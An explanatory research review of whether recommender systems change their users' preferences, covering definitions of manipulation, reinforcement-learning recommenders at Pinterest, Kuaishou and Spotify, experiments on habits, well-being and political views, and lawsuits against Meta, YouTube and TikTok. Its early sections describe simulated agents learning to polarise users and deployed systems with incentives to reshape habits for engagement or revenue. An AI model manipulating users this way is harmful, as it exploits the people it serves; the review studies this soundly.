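A maths program that orders its exercises so that pupils come to enjoy harder ones changes their preferences and scores higher as a result. It would meet both definitions of user tampering, even though a good maths program should have this effect. A definition of manipulation therefore has to distinguish such a program from the polarising agent.

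In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) examine four features that a definition of manipulation might use. The first is an incentive to influence people. An incentive alone is too weak a criterion, since a system may never act on it, and a system without one can still do harm by chance. The second is intent, meaning that the system's behaviour is best understood as planning for an effect on its objective. Requiring intent would exclude the accident with the six outrage items, but researchers have not agreed on how to measure intent.

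The third feature, covertness, separates manipulation from persuasion, where people know about the influence and accept it, and from coercion, where they know about it but don't accept it. But few people understand how their feed works, so almost any recommender could count as covert.

Judging harm, the fourth feature, requires a baseline. If the baseline is the user as they were at the start, every large change looks harmful, including learning something from the news. Some researchers instead use an estimate of how the person's preferences would have shifted without the recommender. Carroll and colleagues point out that "without the recommender" could mean with a chronological feed, a competitor's app or no app at all, and that people can become more polarised without any recommender.

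Some philosophers leave the judgement to the user. *Recommended Selves* (2026) sets out a view of manipulation as hidden influence that exploits people's vulnerabilities and leads them to decisions they cannot endorse as their own. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people in advance what they want, such as how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and asking them after a change whether they approve of it. Neither answer is fully reliable, because someone whom a feed has taught to enjoy outrage may approve of it afterwards, and someone asked in advance might turn down chess videos they would have come to love. Manipulation is clearest when people object both before and after the change.

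A company could also change users' views deliberately, rather than as a side effect of optimising for clicks. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) simulates agents that the operator rewards for polarising or depolarising users.

### From simulated users to real ones

Kasirzadeh and Evans's agent learned to raise its score by polarising users because the researchers had built that possibility into the simulation. They based the effect on research in which people often became more polarised after seeing a lot of content from the other side, but they describe their version as greatly simplified. The simulation has three sources, 30 steps and users whose interests never change for outside reasons. They also chose a simple form of Q-learning because it provably converges on the best policy, which the neural-network versions used in industry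 may fail to find. Their result is therefore good evidence about which policy scores best on the objective, but much weaker evidence about what a real system would learn.

Real preferences may also be hard to change. A small effect would not rule out tampering, because large platforms have enough data to detect very small effects. If showing an item once raised the probability of a later click from 0.20 to 0.2002, an experiment would need about 64 million showings per group to detect it. The video platform that ran the sleep campaign serves more than a thousand times that number every day. Finding the effect in ordinary logs would be much harder, since the system would have to trace a click back through hundreds of earlier recommendations. There may also be no lasting effect if people's tastes return to normal between visits, and only studies of real users can settle whether they do.

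### How far ahead deployed systems look

Another objection is that production systems plan only a few steps ahead, and many do. *RecoMind* (2025), a paper from Pinterest, says that most recommenders choose the item with the best predicted response and that large-scale reinforcement learning is still rare. In it, Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues trained a system to maximise saved videos within a single session, with γ at 0.75, so a save four recommendations later counts for less than a third as much as one now. In a test on 40 million users, the number of videos watched for at least ten seconds rose by 15.8 per cent. With the same γ, the system in the calm and outrage example would show only calm items.

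YouTube's reinforcement-learning recommender, published in 2019, affected which videos entered the ranking stage but did not choose the final page, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). YouTube judged the recommender on watch time.

But the Chinese video app Kuaishou has used a much longer horizon since at least 2023. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that learns to shorten the time between a user's visits. It uses a γ of 0.95 per session, with no discount within a session, so a visit 20 sessions away still has 36 per cent of its weight. After about 100 days, people were opening the app 0.45 per cent more often than under a conventionally tuned formula, and Kuaishou fully launched the system.

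This system has an incentive to change its users, because stronger habits would shorten the gaps between visits just as better recommendations would. But it can influence users only crudely, by setting eight weights in the ranking formula, such as those for likes, comments and long views. It can change these weights with every request but cannot pick a topic or a video.

A later Kuaishou system is designed to change users' attachments directly. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes how it was trained to strengthen the tie between a viewer and a creator, from a first click to following the creator and then to sending paid gifts. In simulation it worked best with γ at 0.9 per interaction, and interactions can be far apart. In a 2024 test on over 20 million users of the company's Kwai live streams,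 revenue rose by 38.6 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 13 to 60), while the number of weekly gift-givers rose by only 5.4 per cent. If most of the revenue comes from gifts, the average giver spent roughly 30 per cent more. Li and colleagues measure "user satisfaction" by session length, watch time and click rate, none of which shows whether the givers were glad to have spent the money.

Other companies reward later behaviour without planning a sequence of recommendations. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) explains how Spotify recommends podcasts according to how much people are likely to engage with them over the next 60 days. The method treats each recommendation separately, so it could not learn to show right-wing posts first so that left-wing ones score better later. It would still favour habit-forming shows, whether or not listeners value the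 habit.

Two of the newest systems credit an item with what users do after seeing it, instead of using reinforcement learning, which their engineers consider too difficult to run in production. *A Long-term Value Prediction Framework In Video Ranking* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system on the shopping site Taobao that credits a video with the time its viewers spend on the same creator's videos over seven days. Pinterest's model, described by Wang and colleagues, credits an image with what the user does later that day. These simpler methods make elaborate strategies for changing the user unlikely, but the incentive remains, because any training target that counts later behaviour gives credit for changing the user as well as for a good match.

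### Whether tampering has occurred outside simulations

The published demonstrations of user tampering are all simulations. Sparr says the thesis does not prove that such tampering is happening, or even that it is possible with current methods. The papers on deployed systems report clicks, visits and revenue, but none tests whether the system changed what users like, or whether its choices depended on doing so.

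Carroll and colleagues see some evidence of a simpler kind of manipulation. Angry posts and clickbait have spread on social media, and companies have had to demote them by hand. This may be because ranking models learned that provocative wording gets clicks, though it could also reflect what people choose to post and read. Clickbait can raise a model's score without changing anyone's preferences, so this is not evidence of user tampering.

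The lack of observed cases of tampering is only weak reassurance, because hardly anyone can look for them. Outside researchers rarely get access to the models, and a company that found tampering in its own product would have good reason not to publish the finding. When Twitter released parts of its code in 2023, it left out the trained model weights, which Carroll and colleagues consider the most important part for a tampering audit.

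A platform could test this itself by training two versions of a system that differed only in γ and checking whether the long-horizon version gave up clicks early on, as the simulated agent did. It would then show both groups of users the same feed and see whether their tastes had diverged. Cai and colleagues compared two horizons, but in a simulator, and they measured only how soon users came back. Users returned after an average of 1.96 days with γ at 0.9 and 2.00 days with γ at zero.

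## Evidence on lasting changes in habits, well-being and views

Simulations can show how much a recommender's metric would improve if it changed its users, but only experiments on real people can test whether feeds do change them. Public debate tends to merge three questions: whether ranking by engagement builds habits that people regret, makes them less happy, or alters their politics. The answers could easily differ, since people might find a feed hard to stop using even if it doesn't affect how they vote.

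Most of the large experiments change how much people use an app, or whether they use it at all. Their results therefore combine the effects of everything in the app, including friends' messages, advertisements, notifications and endless scrolling. Only a few experiments change the order of the posts, and those mostly study politics.

### Habits people would rather not have

In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song define addiction as a combination of habit formation and self-control problems. A habit forms when using an app today makes someone want to use it more tomorrow. People have a self-control problem when they use an app more than they would have chosen in advance. In 2020 the researchers tested for both in about 2,000 American adults with Android phones, tracking their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

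To test for habit, researchers paid a random group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, this group used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the following three weeks, 12 minutes a day less.

To test for self-control problems, the researchers gave some participants a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day, and in most cases people could not override a limit immediately. Although nobody was paid to set limits, 78 per cent set limits that restricted their use and kept them to the end. Use among participants given the tool fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks. On average, they would have given up $4.20 to have the tool for three weeks. Both groups reported losing less sleep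 to their phones and using them less mindlessly.

These results weaken the argument that people must value whatever they spend time on, because setting a limit is also behaviour and shows a preference for spending less time.

Habit makes a self-control problem larger over time. For each minute the paid group cut, they used the apps about 0.34 minutes less over the next three weeks and 0.21 minutes less over the three weeks after that. If this carry-over keeps shrinking at the same rate, it adds up to 0.92 minutes for each minute cut, so a permanent cut of 22 minutes a day would grow to about 42. In the researchers' full model, the figure is 48 minutes, or 31 per cent of use. *Digital addiction*, a later policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, restates this result as a finding that addiction drives about a third of social media use.

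The 22-minute figure was measured, while the 31 per cent figure also depends on assumptions about how habits fade. The "social media" total includes web browsing. The experiment took place early in the coronavirus pandemic with volunteers, who received help setting their limits during the surveys. The researchers expect that offering the tool without this help would have had a smaller effect.

This experiment did not change how a feed was ranked. The nearest evidence on ranking is the lasting rise in late-night use after the sleep-reminder campaign, though the recommender had probably changed too. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that people who switched from a chronological feed to the ranked one were 5.2 percentage points less likely to cut back on X over seven weeks. That is evidence of more use, but they may have been happy with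 it. A better test would randomly assign people to ranked or chronological feeds for several months, offer everyone the time-limit tool, and compare how much each group restricted its own use.

### Happiness with and without the app

For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019), researchers asked 2,743 American Facebook users how much money they would want to give up the site for four weeks. About 1,670 named a price below $102. The researchers paid a random subset of this group to deactivate their accounts until just after the November 2018 midterm elections, and over 90 per cent did so.

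An index of happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety improved by 0.09 standard deviations (SD). If scores follow a normal curve, that would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 54th percentile. The improvement is 25 to 40 per cent of the effect that a review of psychological therapies and self-help programmes found. It is far smaller than the effect the researchers would have estimated by comparing heavy and light users, as much earlier work did. Answers to daily text messages also pointed towards better moods, but the difference was not statistically significant.

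About 80 per cent of those who left Facebook said the break had been good for them, and weeks later the group as a whole was using the app 22 per cent less than the control group. They still wanted substantial sums to stay away for another month, although the break had reduced the amount they asked for by up to 14 per cent. The survey answers suggest that Facebook is mildly harmful, but the amounts people asked for imply that it is worth billions of dollars a month to its users.

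*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger replication from the six weeks before the 2020 US election. About 35,000 people took part, according to PetaPixel's *Stanford Paid 35,000 People to Find Out* (2025). According to Stanford's summary, happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 SD for people who deactivated Facebook and 0.041 SD for those who deactivated Instagram. The Instagram effect is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested (Reason, 2025).

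The control groups in the replication also deactivated their accounts, but only for the first week, so the comparison misses any benefit from that week that lasted until the end of the experiment. In exploratory analysis, the Facebook effect came from people over 35 and the Instagram effect from women under 25, which is a reason to study those groups directly. Both experiments ran just before American elections, when feeds may have been unusually unpleasant.

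The studies make a small average benefit from leaving Facebook fairly likely, but they do not identify its cause. The 2018 participants gained an hour a day and spent more time with friends and family and watching television alone. Ranking may reduce well-being mainly by taking up such time. When Facebook tried largely chronological feeds in 2020, time on the service fell by a fifth. If the benefit of leaving came entirely from the time saved and was proportional to it, cutting use by a fifth would improve well-being by less than 0.02 SD, too little for any of these experiments to detect reliably.

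On X, Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect of the ranked feed on life satisfaction. Their published estimates imply that people who switched from the ranked to the chronological feed gained at most about 0.03 SD over seven weeks. Those who switched the other way could have lost as much as 0.1 SD, but this estimate is less precise because the group was smaller. The Twitter audit described earlier did find that ranked tweets made readers angrier, but brief anger at a tweet may not affect how satisfied people are with their lives.

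### Political views

The largest test of whether feed ranking affects political views took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. Working with Meta, Guess and colleagues (*Science*, 2023) moved randomly chosen volunteers to chronological feeds for three months, in a study with more than 20,000 people on each platform. The chronological feeds changed how much political content people saw and reduced their use of the apps, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or on polarisation.

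A 2025 study in *Science* by Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 Americans for ten days during the 2024 campaign. The extension moved posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic norms up or down the feed. Participants' feelings about the other party became about two points warmer on a 100-point scale when these posts were moved down, and about two points colder when they were moved up.

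These two results are compatible. A chronological feed changes many kinds of content at once, and the effects of those changes may cancel out, whereas the extension changed only one kind. The X study shows that the order of posts can affect how people feel about their opponents, but ten days is too short to show whether the change lasts.

The experiment by Gauthier and colleagues suggests another reason for the null result on Facebook and Instagram. In summer 2023, when X users could choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one of the two and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About three-quarters had been using the ranked feed beforehand and the rest the chronological one, so the study could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and off separately.

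Among the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95 per cent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). For example, 25 per cent of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed. Party identification and dislike of the other party did not change.

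Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on the other 3,759 people. Because this group was three times as large, its estimate is precise enough to rule out a reversal of the same size.

The accounts people follow may explain the difference. The ranked feed contained more posts from political activists than the chronological feed (27 per cent against 22) and fewer from news organisations (11 per cent against 27). People who switched to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts then also appeared in their chronological feeds. Those feeds contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. The Facebook and Instagram volunteers may likewise have been following accounts that the algorithm had shown them years before, so a chronological feed would have kept showing them posts from those accounts.

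This explanation is plausible but unproven. People who had chosen a chronological feed were older and better educated. The researchers adjusted for such differences, but not for unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, that might also affect how people respond to a feed. The shift came mainly from Republicans and independents. It also reflects the whole of X's algorithm under one owner in one summer, so it is unclear how much of the conservative tilt came from optimising for engagement, although posts in the ranked feed did have nearly five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed.

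Nor is the shift evidence of user tampering, since nobody has shown that X's algorithm gained anything from the change in its users' opinions.

In the 2018 experiment, leaving Facebook altogether also reduced an index of political polarisation by 0.16 SD, largely because views on policy became less extreme. Dislike of the other party did not fall significantly. Participants' knowledge of the news fell by 0.19 SD.

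| Experiment | People | Length | Political result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving Facebook, 2018 | About 1,670 | 4 weeks | Less polarised on policy, less informed |
| Chronological Facebook and Instagram feeds, 2020 | Over 20,000 on each | 3 months | No detectable change |
| Switching X's algorithm on, 2023 | 1,206 | 7 weeks | More conservative views, same party loyalties |
| Switching X's algorithm off, 2023 | 3,759 | 7 weeks | No detectable change |
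| Moving hostile posts on X, 2024 | 1,256 | 10 days | About 2 points in feelings about the other party |

### What a null result leaves open

An effect can build too slowly for an experiment to detect. Suppose a ranked feed shifts some attitude by 0.005 SD a month. After three months the shift is 0.015 SD. An experiment with a standard error of 0.015 SD would have an 83% chance of finding no significant effect. If the drift continued for ten years, it would add up to a large change of 0.6 SD.

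The null result is only weak evidence against the slow drift. With no drift at all, the same experiment would find nothing 95 times in 100. Someone who initially thought a drift and no drift equally likely would therefore lower the probability of a drift only slightly, from 50 to 47 per cent. The null result is strong evidence against a faster drift of 0.02 SD a month, because that would have reached 0.06 SD and the experiment would have missed it only twice in 100 tries.

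Society-wide effects are harder still to detect, because they reach the control group too. In a simple model,

outcome = a × (own feed is ranked) + b × (share of the population with ranked feeds)

An experiment that assigns feeds to individuals compares people who differ in the first term but share the second, so it estimates a but gives no information about b, regardless of its size or length. For example, if ranking has made politicians more strident, people assigned a chronological feed still hear the same politicians.

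The two effects can have opposite signs. If only one student quits Instagram, they may lose touch with friends, but the whole class might be happier if everyone quit. The 2018 Facebook researchers therefore warn that their results apply to individuals deciding about their own use, and that deactivating a large share of users would probably have different effects. Estimating b requires comparing whole communities, such as schools or towns, that have different feeds. Without such a comparison, claims that ranking has or has not polarised a country need other evidence.

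Averages can also hide harm to a minority. An average improvement of 0.06 SD could mean that everyone who left Facebook felt very slightly better, or that one person in twenty improved by 1.2 SD and nobody else changed. The participants in these experiments were adults, while much of the legal action concerns children.

### The Los Angeles verdict

On 25 March 2026 a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a 20-year-old woman known in court as KGM, who started using YouTube at six. Huamani and Ortutay (2026) report in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* that jurors decided the companies knew their platforms' design or operation was dangerous to minors, or likely to be, and had not given adequate warning. The jury awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70 per cent. Two of the twelve jurors consistently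 disagreed with the other ten.

The legal question was whether the companies' negligence had been a "substantial factor" in one person's harm. She did not have to prove that it was the main cause, and the verdict does not measure how the apps affect teenagers in general.

The verdict is also weak evidence about ranking. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports that her lawyers focused on endless scrolling, constant notifications, autoplay and beauty filters. The court told jurors to disregard the content she saw, because Section 230, a 1996 federal law, protects companies from liability for what their users post.

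That distinction is easier to draw for endless scrolling, which works the same way whatever the posts are about, than for ranking, which means choosing between posts. Meta has since argued that the woman was addicted to other people's content and not to its platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. This argument would probably be stronger against a lawsuit aimed mainly at ranking.

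Both companies dispute the verdict. Meta pointed to the woman's difficult home life and said that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app". Google said that YouTube is a streaming platform, not a social media site, and that she had spent about a minute a day on its short videos. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, asked in court why people would keep using a product that gave them a bad experience. One possible answer is that people use these products more than they want to. In the digital addiction experiment, most people who could restrict their own use chose to.

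The trial judge refused in early June to order a new trial. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that both companies filed notices of appeal in July.

### The European case against TikTok

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission accused TikTok of breaking the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, in a case that directly targets ranking. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which the feed recommends more of whatever subject a user shows interest in, even when that subject is sadness, isolation or body image. This is the feedback loop described earlier, applied to material that may harm people through repetition.

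These findings are preliminary, so the Commission has not yet decided that TikTok broke the law. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, explains that the findings rest on a platform's duties to assess the risks it creates (Article 34) and to take reasonable measures against them (Article 35). The Commission could therefore win its case without measuring how much the feed harms the average user.

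Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that Commission officials obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with psychologists and psychiatrists, concentrating on videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. The officials say refreshing the feed helps only briefly and tapping "not interested" stops working after a while. They want TikTok to rely on what users explicitly ask for instead of signals such as viewing time. The Commission is keeping its test methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them, so outsiders cannot yet judge how strong this evidence is.

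TikTok can examine and contest the evidence, and faces a fine of up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover if it loses. It did not immediately respond to Martin's request for comment, but three days later Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) reported that the company disputes the findings.

Other cases concern ranking together with the rest of an app's design. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (February 2026) covers endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications as well as the recommender. In August, four American states were trying to prove in court that Meta had designed its apps to hook young users (Sataua, 2026, *Instagram is like a digital cigarette and box of chocolates*).

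| Case | Features at issue | Stage described in these reports |
|---|---|---|
| KGM against Meta and YouTube | Endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications, beauty filters | Jury verdict in March 2026, appealed in July |
| Commission against TikTok, February | Endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications, recommender | Preliminary findings |
| Commission against TikTok, November | Recommender | Preliminary findings |
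| Four states against Meta | Endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications, recommender | Allegations at trial in August 2026 |

In September the Commission also proposed a law, the KIDS Act, that would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Officials told reporters that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this rule.

TikTok may already hold better evidence than either side has published. Martin cites a Bloomberg report on TikTok's internal review of the case of Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. The review found that he had been in a control group of about 10 per cent of users, from whom TikTok withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. One death cannot show whether those changes would have helped. But if TikTok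 chose the group at random, comparing its members with other users would separate the effects of the changes from those of scrolling, autoplay and notifications, and the group would be large enough to study teenagers separately.

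## How creators adapt, and what happened at Facebook after 2018

A control group like TikTok's can show how a ranking change affects viewers, but it reveals little about the effect on creators, meaning anyone who posts in the hope of an audience. Creators notice which of their posts reach people and make more posts like those. Adapting takes time, because they first have to see that their reach has changed and work out what the new ranking rewards.

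### Why tests on users miss creators

Suppose a newspaper can write each story in a measured style or an angry one. Under the current formula, a measured story gets 10,000 views and an angry one gets 8,000. Under a new formula that favours comments, the measured story would get 8,000 and the angry one 20,000. The newspaper's best choice depends on how many users have the new formula.

| Share of users on the new formula | Views if measured | Views if angry |
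|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| 1% | 9,980 | 8,120 |
| 14.3% | 9,714 | 9,714 |
| 50% | 9,000 | 14,000 |
| 100% | 8,000 | 20,000 |

When the new formula is tested on 1 per cent of users, the newspaper keeps publishing measured stories because switching to angry ones would lose it readers. The test therefore shows only how people respond to measured stories in a new order. Running it for a year would not help, because the newspaper has no reason to change until about one user in seven has the new formula. After a full launch, angry stories get two and a half times as many views as measured ones.

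Comparison with a holdout group that keeps the old formula doesn't reveal the change either, because once the newspaper writes only angry stories, that group sees them too.

The same problem affects tests that remove ranking. Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021) describes an experiment from February 2018 in which Facebook switched off almost all ranking for 0.05 per cent of its users. These people hid 50 per cent more posts, according to the internal report quoted in Birchtree's *Facebook Switched to a Reverse-Chronological Timeline*. But their friends were still writing for a ranked feed, and they had accepted those friends while ranking was on. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin's *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* describes a presentation from May 2018 in which an employee argued that ranking removes almost any downside to accepting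 a friend request from someone you barely know, because the feed will hide most of their posts. Without ranking, all those posts appear. If Facebook had switched everyone over, people might have removed some of these friends, so the test probably made a chronological Facebook look worse than it would eventually have become.

Platforms could assign creators, rather than viewers, to test groups. *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (2022) explains that this is hard because creators in separate groups would each have to reach only some of the viewers. *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference* (2024) describes tests that do assign creators, to evaluate algorithms that promote some creators' work, but the groups in these tests compete for the same places in the feed. If a boost moves ten views from each creator in the control group to each one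 in the test group, the groups will differ by 20 views per creator, even though boosting every creator would gain none of them any views.

LinkedIn has used an experimental design called an ego cluster, which changes the feeds of one member's contacts so that the member gets roughly the response they would get if the change were launched to everyone. *Feedback Shaping* (2021) reports that a ranking model meant to encourage posting led to 4.9 per cent more public contributors receiving a timely response. That figure measures responses, so it cannot show whether members began to write differently.

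The most complete solution is to close off part of the platform, so that 1 per cent of viewers see only posts from 1 per cent of creators. The new formula then applies to those creators' whole audience, but viewers have far fewer posts to choose from. In the earlier example of selection from a pool, cutting a million posts to a thousand lowered the top score from 6.9 to 4.6, a loss of a third. *The Price of Isolation* (2026) shows that the average creator loses the same proportion of engagement as the average viewer, because each interaction involves one of each. A platform would have to accept that loss for as long as creators take to adapt.

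### A contest between two creators

Theory can suggest where adaptation would end. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model creators who compete to have their posts recommended. Each creator makes one post and chooses how much quality and how much bait, such as a misleading headline or an insult, to put into it. One version of the model, based on Twitter, uses these formulas:

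engagement = quality + bait

benefit to the user = α + quality − bait/t

cost to the creator = quality + γ × bait

Here α is the benefit of a post that took no effort, t is how well users tolerate bait, and γ is the effort bait takes relative to quality. γ is at least 0 and less than 1, so raising engagement always takes less effort with bait than with quality.

The creators choose first. A user then arrives, and the platform excludes any post that would leave that user worse off than seeing nothing. It recommends the remaining post with the highest engagement. That post's creator earns 1, and all the creators incur their costs whether or not they win.

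The simplest case has two creators, with γ = 0 and both α and t equal to 1. Since bait then takes no effort and raises engagement, each creator adds it until the user gets no benefit, which happens when bait equals 1 + quality. Engagement is then 1 + 2 × quality, so the higher-quality post wins.

Quality takes effort, and neither creator can settle on a fixed level of it. If one always chose 0.3, the other could choose 0.31 and win every time. Each would keep going slightly higher than the other until quality reached 1, where winning is worth no more than the effort it takes, and the loser would do better to drop to zero.

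The contest is stable only if the creators are unpredictable. If each picks a quality between 0 and 1 at random, with every level equally likely, a post of quality 0.3 wins 30 per cent of the time, so it earns 0.3 on average, the same as it costs to make. Every other level also breaks even, and neither creator can gain by changing strategy. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium.

On average, the better of two such posts has a quality of two-thirds. The table compares this outcome with the outcomes under two other ranking rules, and with a case in which bait takes half as much effort as quality.

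| Ranking rule | Quality | Bait | Engagement | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement, free bait | 0.67 | 1.67 | 2.33 | 0 |
| Engagement, bait at half the cost of quality | 0.14 | 1.06 | 1.19 | 0.08 |
| Quality | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| Random choice | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When posts are chosen at random, creators gain nothing from putting effort into quality or bait, so they make plain posts that are each worth 1 to the user. Engagement ranking produces higher-quality posts, but users get less from them because creators use all the extra quality to get users to tolerate more bait. Immorlica and colleagues prove that engagement ranking is worse for users than random choice whenever all users tolerate bait equally and an effortless post has some value. If an effortless post has no value, users get nothing under either rule.

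A platform that switched from showing posts at random to ranking them by engagement would see no harm on the first day, when no posts contained bait yet.

### Where the model's result changes

Surprisingly, the second row of the table shows that quality falls when bait takes more effort to produce. Creators still need bait to win, and the extra effort leaves them less for quality. Immorlica and colleagues therefore suggest that platforms could raise quality by publishing their formulas, because creators would no longer have to work to discover what succeeds. They cite Twitter's release of its code in 2023 as an encouraging example. In the table, however, users benefit slightly more when bait takes more effort, so publishing a formula might improve the average post without making users better off.

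The effect of engagement ranking also depends on how much users differ. A post with just enough quality to keep impatient users still gives some benefit to more tolerant ones. Engagement ranking can serve users better than random choice when two groups are fairly similar, but it can again be worse than random choice when they are far apart.

When there are many distinct groups of users, ranking by engagement can even produce less engagement than ranking by quality. Each creator aims at one group, so even those who win get a small audience and have little reason to invest. Ranking by quality avoids this, but the platform would need a way to measure quality. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that even a rough measure based on occasional user feedback might be worthwhile.

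The model also predicts that good posts will contain more bait than poor ones, which would explain why careful reporting sometimes appears under a lurid headline. Immorlica and colleagues tested this using responses from 1,730 people, collected by the researchers behind the Twitter audit described earlier. They used likes as a measure of quality and the author's anger as a measure of bait, and found a weak positive correlation (0.13) between the two in the ranked feed. This gives the prediction little support, because likes are a form of engagement and people may like an angry tweet for its anger.

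Users in the model know whether a post is worth their time before they open it. Real clickbait works because readers don't know this, so creators can probably use more bait than the model allows without losing readers, at least until readers learn to avoid those creators.

### Why Facebook wanted more comments

Facebook's experience after 2018 shows how real publishers and politicians responded to a new objective. Much of the evidence comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed to American regulators and Congress in 2021. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) first reported the story in the *Wall Street Journal* article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*.

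Through 2017, Facebook's users commented, liked and reshared less. They had been posting less about their own lives for years, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using the site. A data scientist later wrote that the teams involved "never really figured out why metrics declined", although they came to suspect that video and other professional content had crowded out posts from friends.

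In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg gave the public a different reason for changing the feed. He said research had found that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others, and that he expected the time people spent on Facebook to fall. Both were reasons to adopt the same metric, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI).

### Choosing the weights in a month

In *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report, Metz describes an internal note from 21 December 2017 on how Facebook chose the metric's weights. The News Feed team had adopted the goal in November and wanted a formula by the end of the year, so it had a little over a month to decide how heavily to weight a comment relative to a like.

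Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. People cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction. Facebook also studied experiments in which some posts got slightly more likes or comments than usual, and used the results to predict how many more posts the extra feedback would lead people to write.

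When Facebook considered how the formula would affect the supply of posts, it looked at how many people would write posts, but not at what they would write about. Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the nonprofit Data & Society, told Metz that the document did not mention asking people about the content of posts.

The note gave these weights for the first half of 2018:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
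| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz report that an event reply earned 30 points. An interaction was significant if it contained at least five different words or similar units of text. Messages and reshares also qualified if they contained a photo or video. Facebook could multiply the points by 0.5 if the two people only belonged to the same group, and by 0.3 if they were strangers.

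Some of the weights matched the survey responses poorly. Many people had said they placed little value on others resharing their posts, yet even a reshare without text counted as much as five likes.

Nieman Lab (2021) reproduces a message in which a Facebook employee asked whether giving emoji reactions five times the weight of likes would fill the feed with controversial posts. A colleague replied that it was possible.

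Facebook announced the change on 11 January 2018 in *Bringing People Closer Together*. Mosseri (2018), then head of News Feed, warned publishers and businesses that their posts would reach fewer people. Posts that rarely drew reactions or comments could lose the most reach, while those that started conversations between friends would lose less. Facebook would also keep demoting "engagement bait", posts that goad people into commenting. Publishers now knew what the new formula rewarded, and falling traffic soon gave many of them a reason to pursue it. In the first half of 2018, BuzzFeed's traffic was 13 per cent lower than in the previous six months, and Breitbart's was 46 per cent lower.

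### A successful metric and an angrier feed

The change worked by the usual standards of a launch test. Tests in August 2018 showed that it slowed the decline in comments and mostly raised the number of daily users, though time spent on the platform fell. An internal review in November 2019 called it "beneficial for most metrics", including revenue.

Results varied between countries. By April 2018, optimising for meaningful social interactions (MSI) was reducing daily use on Android phones in India, and by the end of September Facebook had chosen to optimise for a mixture of MSI and video in 11 countries. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI no longer increased the number of visits.

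Facebook surveyed users repeatedly in summer 2018, and many said the quality of their feeds had fallen. The reports do not give the number who felt this way or show whether people without the new ranking felt the same.

That autumn Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, complained to Facebook that the formula rewarded divisive posts. One BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If every comment had met the length requirement and come from a friend, the comments would have counted as much as 480,000 likes. Articles about animals and self-care did poorly. Peretti wrote that BuzzFeed's staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for traffic and had an interest in reversing the change, but the complaint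 also described how its own staff were responding.

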